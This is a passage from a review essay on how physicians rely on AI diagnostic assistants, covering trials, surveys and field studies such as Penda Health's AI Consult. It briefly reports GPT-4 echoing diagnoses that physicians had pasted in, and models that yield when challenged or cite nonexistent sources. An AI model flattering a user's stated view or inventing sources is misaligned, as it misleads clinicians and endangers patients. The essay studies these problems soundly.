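where w is the weight the expert gives to the advice. In their analysis, the model's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and for more under time pressure. So an expert who first said 20% and then saw a wrong estimate of 40% would finish near 30%, on the wrong side of the line. But the same habit would help her when 40% was right. Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, and a weight near one half is not in itself a sign of bias. It becomes harmful when she gives the same weight to a bad estimate as to a good one.

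Experts relied on the model less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident with the model's help relied on it more. The result applies only loosely to the breathless man, because a diagnosis in words cannot fall halfway between pneumonia and a clot.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer by coincidence

A physician can make the same wrong diagnosis as the system without being influenced by it. The breathless man's fever and cloudy patch would lead many physicians to diagnose pneumonia even without the system's advice. An experiment that counts every shared mistake as over-reliance will therefore overestimate how often physicians rely too much on the system.

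Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a good way to correct for this. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with difficult simulated patients played by a language model. A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o listened to each conversation. In randomly chosen consultations, it showed the physician possible diagnoses with brief reasons. In the others, it produced diagnoses in the background without showing them to the physician.

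Physicians' first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong leading suggestion 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% when they could not, so about two-thirds of the agreement would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of over-reliance than the full 55.8%, though with so few physicians it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

The assistant still helped on balance. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. The comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because the unassisted physicians could not use reference works. One of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

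### Physicians who could ask whatever they liked

Physicians who doubt a chatbot's answer can question it, which seems to offer a simple protection against wrong advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported an early, discouraging result. In the study, 50 physicians worked through written cases, randomly assigned to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

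The physicians with GPT-4 would have done much better by copying it, so on average their problem looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance. The trial can't confirm this, because its score combines the diagnoses with the reasoning behind them and doesn't show how often physicians followed right or wrong advice. The researchers suspected that the physicians did not know how to question a chatbot well. Nearly a third of the physicians had never used generative AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a later trial in which 92 physicians made treatment and testing decisions. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with only conventional resources.

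Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the cases and scoring of the 2024 trial but changed how physicians worked with GPT-4. Their instructions had the model analyse the case, list where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and comment on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss any of this with the model. One group saw the model's analysis before writing their own, while the other committed to their own answers first.

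The 70 physicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they went first. The comparison figure of 75% comes from the answers that the physicians who went first gave before getting the model's help. Some of their gain may therefore come from looking at each case a second time. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 result to the new way of working, because the model alone scored about the same in both trials. But only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024, so practice with chatbots could also explain part of the improvement.

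In one exchange, GPT-4 described a patient as having a fever, and the physician objected that the case did not say so. GPT-4's reply acknowledged that the recorded temperature, 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), was below the usual threshold. The physician could check this mistake against the case description, but a false claim about whether clots cause fever would have been harder to catch this way. A model that readily changes its answer when challenged may also do so when the answer was right.

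### Committing to a diagnosis first

The trial by Everett and colleagues is also the best test so far of whether physicians should write down their own diagnosis before seeing the system's. Writing it down first gave no overall advantage. The group that saw the system's diagnosis first scored 3 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, that group scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

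This seems to conflict with the advice of Xu and colleagues, who found that physicians deferred more when the system's answer came first. But more deference raises a physician's score when the system is much better than she is, as it was here. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not separate right advice from wrong, so their result cannot show whether committing to an answer first would have protected physicians from wrong advice. The nearest evidence is that after physicians who had committed to an answer saw the model's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

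Committing first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), but the difference was not significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

The order can affect the system as well as the physician. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. Although GPT-4 had instructions to form its own view, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 of these cases. In 29 cases where the model went first, the figure was 3%, which is oddly low given that those physicians had read the model's list before writing theirs. This fits what Linzmayer and Elhadad found when they added one confident sentence to a medical question. If the breathless man's physician types "I think this is pneumonia" and the system agrees,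 she may count its answer as a second opinion when it is partly her own. She can avoid this by writing her diagnosis where the system cannot read it.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also had physicians answer alone before showing them a language model's answer and then its chain of thought. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the chain of thought did not reduce the effect. The confidence intervals for the odds run from about 6 or 7 into the thousands, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a physician who was already right should have ignored the bad advice.

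### Asking physicians whether the system is right

In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tried a very simple remedy with 20 Japanese physicians. Each physician read 20 cases based on real patients. Every case came with a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, a program that questions patients in the waiting room. The researchers chose the cases so that half the lists lacked the right diagnosis. Physicians in one group had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list before giving their own.

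The physicians who had to answer this question were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%. The difference was not significant, and with ten physicians in each group the true effect could be anything from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 13.

The answers to the question are more informative. Physicians said yes to 87 of the 100 lists that contained the right diagnosis, but also to 64 of the 100 that did not. They were only slightly able to tell good lists from bad ones, and the question gave them no new way to do so. Nobody asked the other group, so we don't know whether the question made physicians trust bad lists more or less. Afterwards, the physicians who were asked estimated the program's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group. This difference was not significant either, but it raises the concern that the question might lead physicians to trust the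 program more, rather than more selectively.

Physicians who judged a list correctly were right about the diagnosis 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% for those who misjudged it. A physician who already recognises the disease can easily see whether it is on the list, so the same knowledge would produce both a correct judgement and a correct diagnosis. The difference therefore does not show that judging the system better leads to better diagnoses. The paper does not report diagnostic accuracy separately for good and bad lists. It also does not measure any extra time taken, because everyone had three minutes per case.

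Sakamoto and colleagues suspect that the remedy failed because nothing warned physicians when they were trusting the program too much. Such warnings had worked in an experiment with a drone simulator, but that task was very different from diagnosis. Teaching people where a system tends to fail is another possibility, but Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tested their training only on laypeople.

### Showing that an answer is uncertain

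Qazi and his colleagues tested a warning on physicians in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The 72 participants had training in AI and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

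The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most encouraging result for any remedy, and it comes from a trial that was designed around wrong advice. But the published summary gives only the average over all six cases, and a hospital would need to know how it divides between right and wrong advice:

| Possible explanation of the result | Cases with errors | Cases without errors | Net effect if 1 answer in 10 is wrong |
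|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings help with errors and do no harm | +15.2 points | 0 | +1.5 points |
| Warnings help with errors but undermine good advice | +20.2 points | −5 points | −2.5 points |

Both rows would give an average of 7.6 points in the trial, where half the cases had errors. In practice, where most answers are right, the second kind of warning would do more harm than good. The trial also can't separate the effect of the coloured light from that of the general accuracy figure. The summary does not report how long physicians took.

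The three models behind the light might well wrongly agree on green in cases like those in *ClinEdge* where most systems made the same mistake. A model's stated confidence has a similar weakness. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that his team saw models give the same confidence score to a patient unlike any in their training as to a textbook case. A physician who takes such scores at face value would have no warning to be more careful with the unusual patient.

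### Arguments against the answer, from the system or from another model

The breathless man's physician would benefit from a reminder that pneumonia does not explain his swollen calf. Fok and Weld's maze with three exits suggests that she needs the evidence for and against each diagnosis. GPT-4 wrote roughly that in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and physicians did well with it. The trial does not show that the comparison was the reason, because both groups could see it and nobody received the same model's answer with only the evidence in its favour. The model also failed to produce the comparison in 10% of the cases where the physician went first. No one has measured how opposing evidence changes how often physicians follow wrong advice, or how often they follow right advice.

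In that trial, the same model wrote both the answer and the criticism, and a model that missed the calf once may miss it again. A second model might catch it. In the trial of traffic lights, three other models rated ChatGPT's recommendations, but physicians saw the rating as a number and a colour, with no argument they could check against the patient. None of the trials here gave physicians a written criticism by a second model, so it is unknown how one would affect their response to right and wrong advice, or how much time it would take.

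We can roughly estimate how such a critic might perform from the rates Linzmayer and Elhadad found for a model that read only visible answers. That model caught at most 32% of misled answers and wrongly flagged 5% of clean cases. If the same rates held for ordinary errors, and a system was right for 80 patients in 100, the critic would flag about ten answers, six of them wrong and four right, and would miss the other 14 wrong answers. Its arguments would have to be good enough for a physician to tell the six from the four, and she would have to remember that the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

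## What physicians report and what is seen in practice

In the experiments so far, researchers chose what physicians would see and measured how they responded. In surveys and interviews, physicians say what they would like to see, and in field studies, researchers observe systems that clinics already use. Physicians have asked for explanations since MYCIN, but the explanations they prefer are not always the ones that would help them reject a wrong answer.

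### A ranking from 1981

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems*, asked 146 physicians what they would demand of a program that gives medical advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61, who had not, taught at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby. The physicians rated 15 possible demands from −2 to +2, with higher numbers for more important ones. The table shows eight of these demands.

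| Rank | The system should | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| 2 | Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 4 | Make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| 7 | Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| 13 | Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
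| 14 | Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| 15 | Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The questionnaire can't show whether these physicians cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Its 15 demands included perfection, which nobody expects of a human consultant either, but not ordinary accuracy, such as being right as often as a specialist. The physicians also rated each demand separately, so they never had to choose between accuracy and explanations. A hospital therefore can't use this ranking to decide between a system that is right for 85 patients in 100 but gives no explanations and one that gives explanations but is right for only 80.

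Teach and Shortliffe predicted that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate. They recommended "understandable and persuasive" explanations. Persuasive explanations may well get physicians to use a system, but they can also lead physicians to accept its mistakes, as happened with the medical students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues.

The sample probably overrepresented people interested in computers, since more than half had chosen to take the course and only 41% of the others who received the questionnaire returned it. Half of the course participants filled it in again after the course. They demanded more of these systems overall than before but ranked their demands in the same order, so the wish for explanations did not come merely from knowing little about computers.

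In the recent study *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as reasons to trust a system, although participants still consistently asked for explanations. The apparent drop in explainability's rank since 1981 doesn't show that opinion has changed, because the earlier list included neither validation nor bias.

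### Reasons for one patient, or a tool's weak points

A physician who asks for an explanation may want to know why the system diagnosed pneumonia in a particular man, and may also want to know for which patients the system tends to be wrong. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, heard both requests when they interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine that a program warned of an imminent cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians to imagine that a program gave a high-risk score to a patient who seemed generally well.

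The clinicians wanted to know which findings had produced the alert so that they could compare the system's conclusion with their own. They also wanted reasons they could give patients and colleagues for their decisions. Any medically sound reasons can justify a decision, but a physician can find out why the system's conclusion differs from hers only if the explanation is faithful to how the system reached it.

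The clinicians also wanted to know when a model had not used part of a patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it did worse. A note that the breathless man's record contains no surgical history would help his physician more than another sentence about his fever, because it would prompt her to ask him about operations. The software could produce this note from just a list of the items such a record should contain, without any account of why the model chose pneumonia.

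Some of the other requests depended on how much time the clinicians had. They thought seeing similar past patients could help with a diagnosis, but did not want to look through such cases in an emergency. They liked the idea of a certainty score, and suggested that a program could give no alert when its score was low, because they already received too many alerts.

All ten clinicians said they would learn when to rely on a tool by comparing its predictions with what happened to their own patients. This is a slow way to discover a rare error. If a system misses a clot in one of every 200 breathless patients, a physician who treats two such patients a week will see the error about once every two years.

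Pathologists have asked for this knowledge before they start using a program. Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a program's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons for each prediction, including the program's known strengths and limitations and what its designers had optimised it to do. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

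Physicians have good reason to care about a designer's goal. A program set to miss as few cancers as possible will raise more false alarms, so a positive result from it is weaker evidence than the same result from a program that is more cautious about flagging cancer. An explanation of one tissue sample would not normally include this. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues describe how a team wrote training materials for users of a program that helps to grade prostate cancer, and how writing them changed the team's own understanding of what users needed.

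The rules that Mozannar, Lee and colleagues generated about a system's errors would partly meet the pathologists' request.

### What eight specialists found missing

Physicians are more specific when they have explanations in front of them. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, recruited eight physicians from two German epilepsy centres. The physicians read reports of ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Each patient had had an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which can look like epilepsy but has a psychological cause. The physicians first gave their own diagnosis and reasons, then rated three explanations of the computer's diagnosis. A program had built each of them from a template:

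- The attribution template names two findings that make the diagnosis likely.
- The counterfactual template names two findings for each of the other diagnoses and states that the patient would probably have that diagnosis if those findings had been different.
- The exclusion template names two findings for each of the other diagnoses and states that they probably rule it out.

The physicians found the attribution explanations the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They thought all three kinds left out important findings, and most would not use any of them to explain a case to a colleague.

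Their low ratings for exclusion are surprising, because ruling out other diagnoses was one of the most common patterns in the reasons they had written themselves. They probably rated it low because two findings are seldom enough to rule anything out. Liedeker and colleagues note that no single symptom settles this diagnosis and that physicians often have to combine several weak arguments. When a physician writes that nothing suggests another diagnosis, she has considered the whole report, but the template shows her only two findings.

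In interviews afterwards, the physicians said that nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how certain the predictions were, so they did not know whether to trust them. They also disliked getting the same kinds of explanation for every patient. They suggested more detail for difficult cases and for less experienced doctors, but disagreed about how much to add. Some wanted statistics or graphics, while others feared that too much information would overwhelm them.

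The attribution explanations may have seemed plausible partly because the researchers had adjusted them. Their program started with the two findings that had most influenced the computer's diagnosis. If medical experts had not listed one of these as relevant, the program replaced it with a less influential finding that they had listed. Suppose the heading "chest infection pathway" had led a system to diagnose pneumonia. The program would have removed the heading and perhaps put the patient's fever in its place. The explanation would have become more plausible but less faithful, and the physician would have lost her best clue to the error.

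The study also can't show how these explanations affect a physician who is about to make a mistake. All eight physicians gave the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases, and the paper does not report separate ratings for explanations of wrong predictions.

### Preferences and trust in wrong answers

Physicians often prefer explanations that combine several kinds of information. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh chose between explanations of a program's estimates of the risk to mothers' health. They preferred explanations that combined if-then rules with numbers showing how much each finding had contributed in 30 of 42 choices. Eleven clinicians chose this kind for the low-risk patient and eleven for the medium-risk patient, but only eight chose it for the high-risk patient, whose case was the most complex.

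Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians rated a written report combined with a box around the relevant part of the image highest. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the kinds of explanation studied.

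That figure shows that physicians who want explanations can still accept wrong answers, but not whether the explanations made them more or less trusting. Testing that would require showing other physicians the same false diagnoses without explanations. Kayser and colleagues made such comparisons, and their participants liked text explanations best, although text did not make them better at catching errors.

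Patients may want different explanations from physicians. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but these stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. The German specialists rated counterfactuals below attribution. A hospital that gives both groups the same explanation may therefore disappoint one of them, although satisfaction does not show whether either group would notice a mistake.

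### Explanations that nobody opens

In many experiments, the explanation automatically appears beside the answer, but in practice the physician may have to click to see it. A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of a risk-prediction tool in HIV care, would open the explanation if the prediction conflicted with their own feeling about the patient, but saw little reason to if the two matched.

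This habit saves time, but it fails when the physician and the system make the same mistake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a physician would be right by herself for 70 patients in 100 and the system for 80:

| Who is right | Patients | Does she open the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 62 | No |
| Only the system | 18 | Yes |
| Only the physician | 8 | Yes |
| Neither, and they give different diagnoses | 3 | Yes |
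| Neither, and they give the same diagnosis | 9 | No |

The system is wrong for 20 patients, but she reads its reasons for only 11 of them. The breathless man would probably be among the other nine, in the last row, because his fever and cloudy patch suggest pneumonia to her as well. Even an explanation that exposed the system's error would not help him, because she would not read it. A good explanation could persuade her to accept the system's correct diagnosis for the 18 patients in the second row, but a persuasive one could also talk her out of her own correct diagnosis for the eight in the third row.

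Physicians may also read fewer explanations as they get used to a tool. Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in interviews that explanations mattered most for clinicians' initial trust and became less important as clinicians learned from experience how useful the tool was. This is sensible if the tool has proved reliable, but a physician who has stopped reading the explanations will not notice an unusual one when a rare error occurs. An experiment of an hour or two can't measure this change.

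*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports from the same interviews that clinicians expected to need explanations more for complex decisions. One nurse contrasted predicting when a bed would become free with diagnosing pneumonia that could be confused with another lung disease. Another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Several clinicians preferred explanations that fitted the way they already thought, and a senior doctor in newborn care liked one method because "it fits with my ground truth". This preference favours explanations that confirm a physician's first impression.

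### Satisfaction with answers to real questions

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in their practice in late 2024. But researchers still had not sufficiently tested the practical value of explanations in real-world settings, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from real AI systems.

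Researchers at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel studied how physicians judge answers to questions from real, complex cases. They compared answers from language models with the work of trained human researchers. Physicians gave both blinded ratings, without knowing who or what had produced the answer, and unblinded ones. Blinding matters because a physician who knows that a famous model wrote an answer may judge the model's reputation as well as the text.

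The study appeared in *PLOS Digital Health* in March 2026. According to MedINT's press release *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), physicians' satisfaction with the models' answers did not correlate with factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness. Some answers sounded authoritative but misinterpreted important laboratory values or cited irrelevant or nonexistent sources. One question concerned a pregnant woman with a rare clotting disorder who was due to have a caesarean section. Her physicians had to decide whether she needed medication before the anaesthetic, and the models did poorly at combining what is known about her disorder, the anaesthetic and the pregnancy.

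If the finding about satisfaction is right, a hospital can't identify a safe system by asking its physicians how much they like the answers. But the release gives no figures for the sample size or the strength of the relationship, so the release is weak evidence. MedINT also had an interest in the result, because its clinical team took part in the study and it sells a service that helps clinicians check sources. The company concludes that physicians need to see where information comes from. That may be true, but evidence that models cite bad sources does not show that physicians would check them.

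### AI Consult in Nairobi

The largest early test of a language model in ordinary care took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits, some to clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult and some to clinicians who did not. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI employees took part in the study. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have shorter training than physicians but diagnose and treat patients themselves.

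With AI Consult, the clinician records the visit as usual instead of asking for a diagnosis, and at several points the model checks her notes for possible errors. A green signal means the model found no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, with a written comment she may open. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and she has to view the comment before she continues. She can then change her plan or leave it as it was.

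To measure how often clinicians acted on the warnings, the researchers tracked the share of visits that still had a red signal at the end. Among clinicians who could see the tool, this share fell from 35–40% at the start to about 20%. It stayed near 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran in the background, hidden from clinicians. Uptake was much weaker before managers and experienced colleagues at Penda encouraged clinicians to respond to the signals.

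Independent physicians then reviewed the notes from a random sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or one diagnostic error avoided in about every 18 visits. The study found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later reported not feeling better. The reviewers also judged care only from the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care if AI Consult led clinicians to write down symptoms and reasoning they would otherwise have left out.

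Even if the whole improvement is real, the explanations may not have caused it. The clinicians with AI Consult also got a coloured signal, a forced pause when the signal was red, and encouragement from colleagues. A red signal alone might have made them reconsider. To find out, Penda would have to give some clinicians the signal with the written comment and others only the signal.

The falling share of red signals also does not show whether clinicians followed the tool only when it was right. A clinician may clear a red signal by correcting a real error or by changing a sound plan in response to a mistaken warning. The overall fall in errors suggests only that the tool did more good than harm.

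### An error caught without an explanation

In *When AI Overrides the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), Lisa Bannon of the *Wall Street Journal* describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California who received an alert that her patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong. The system had linked the patient's high white blood cell count to infection, but he had leukaemia, which can raise the count by itself.

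The alert gave no explanation, and she recognised the error from what she knew about the patient and his disease. She drew his blood for tests anyway, because the hospital's rules required it unless a doctor approved an exception, and she feared discipline if she was wrong. An explanation that cited the white cell count might have helped her convince a doctor, but it would not by itself have given her the authority to ignore the alert.

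Beebe is a nurse, and the system produced alerts instead of answering questions, but physicians can face similar pressure. If a hospital requires a physician to justify every departure from the system's advice but not following it, she may order antibiotics for the breathless man even though the explanation has made her doubt that he has pneumonia.

Such stories can't show how often explanations help. Errors are more likely to reach journalists and medical journals if somebody noticed them, and a physician who followed a wrong diagnosis may never learn that it was wrong. Her memory of what convinced her may also change once she knows the outcome. A hospital could collect better cases by having physicians enter a diagnosis before they see the system's answer and again after they read its explanation. It could then compare both entries with the final diagnosis, including in cases that drew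 no complaint.
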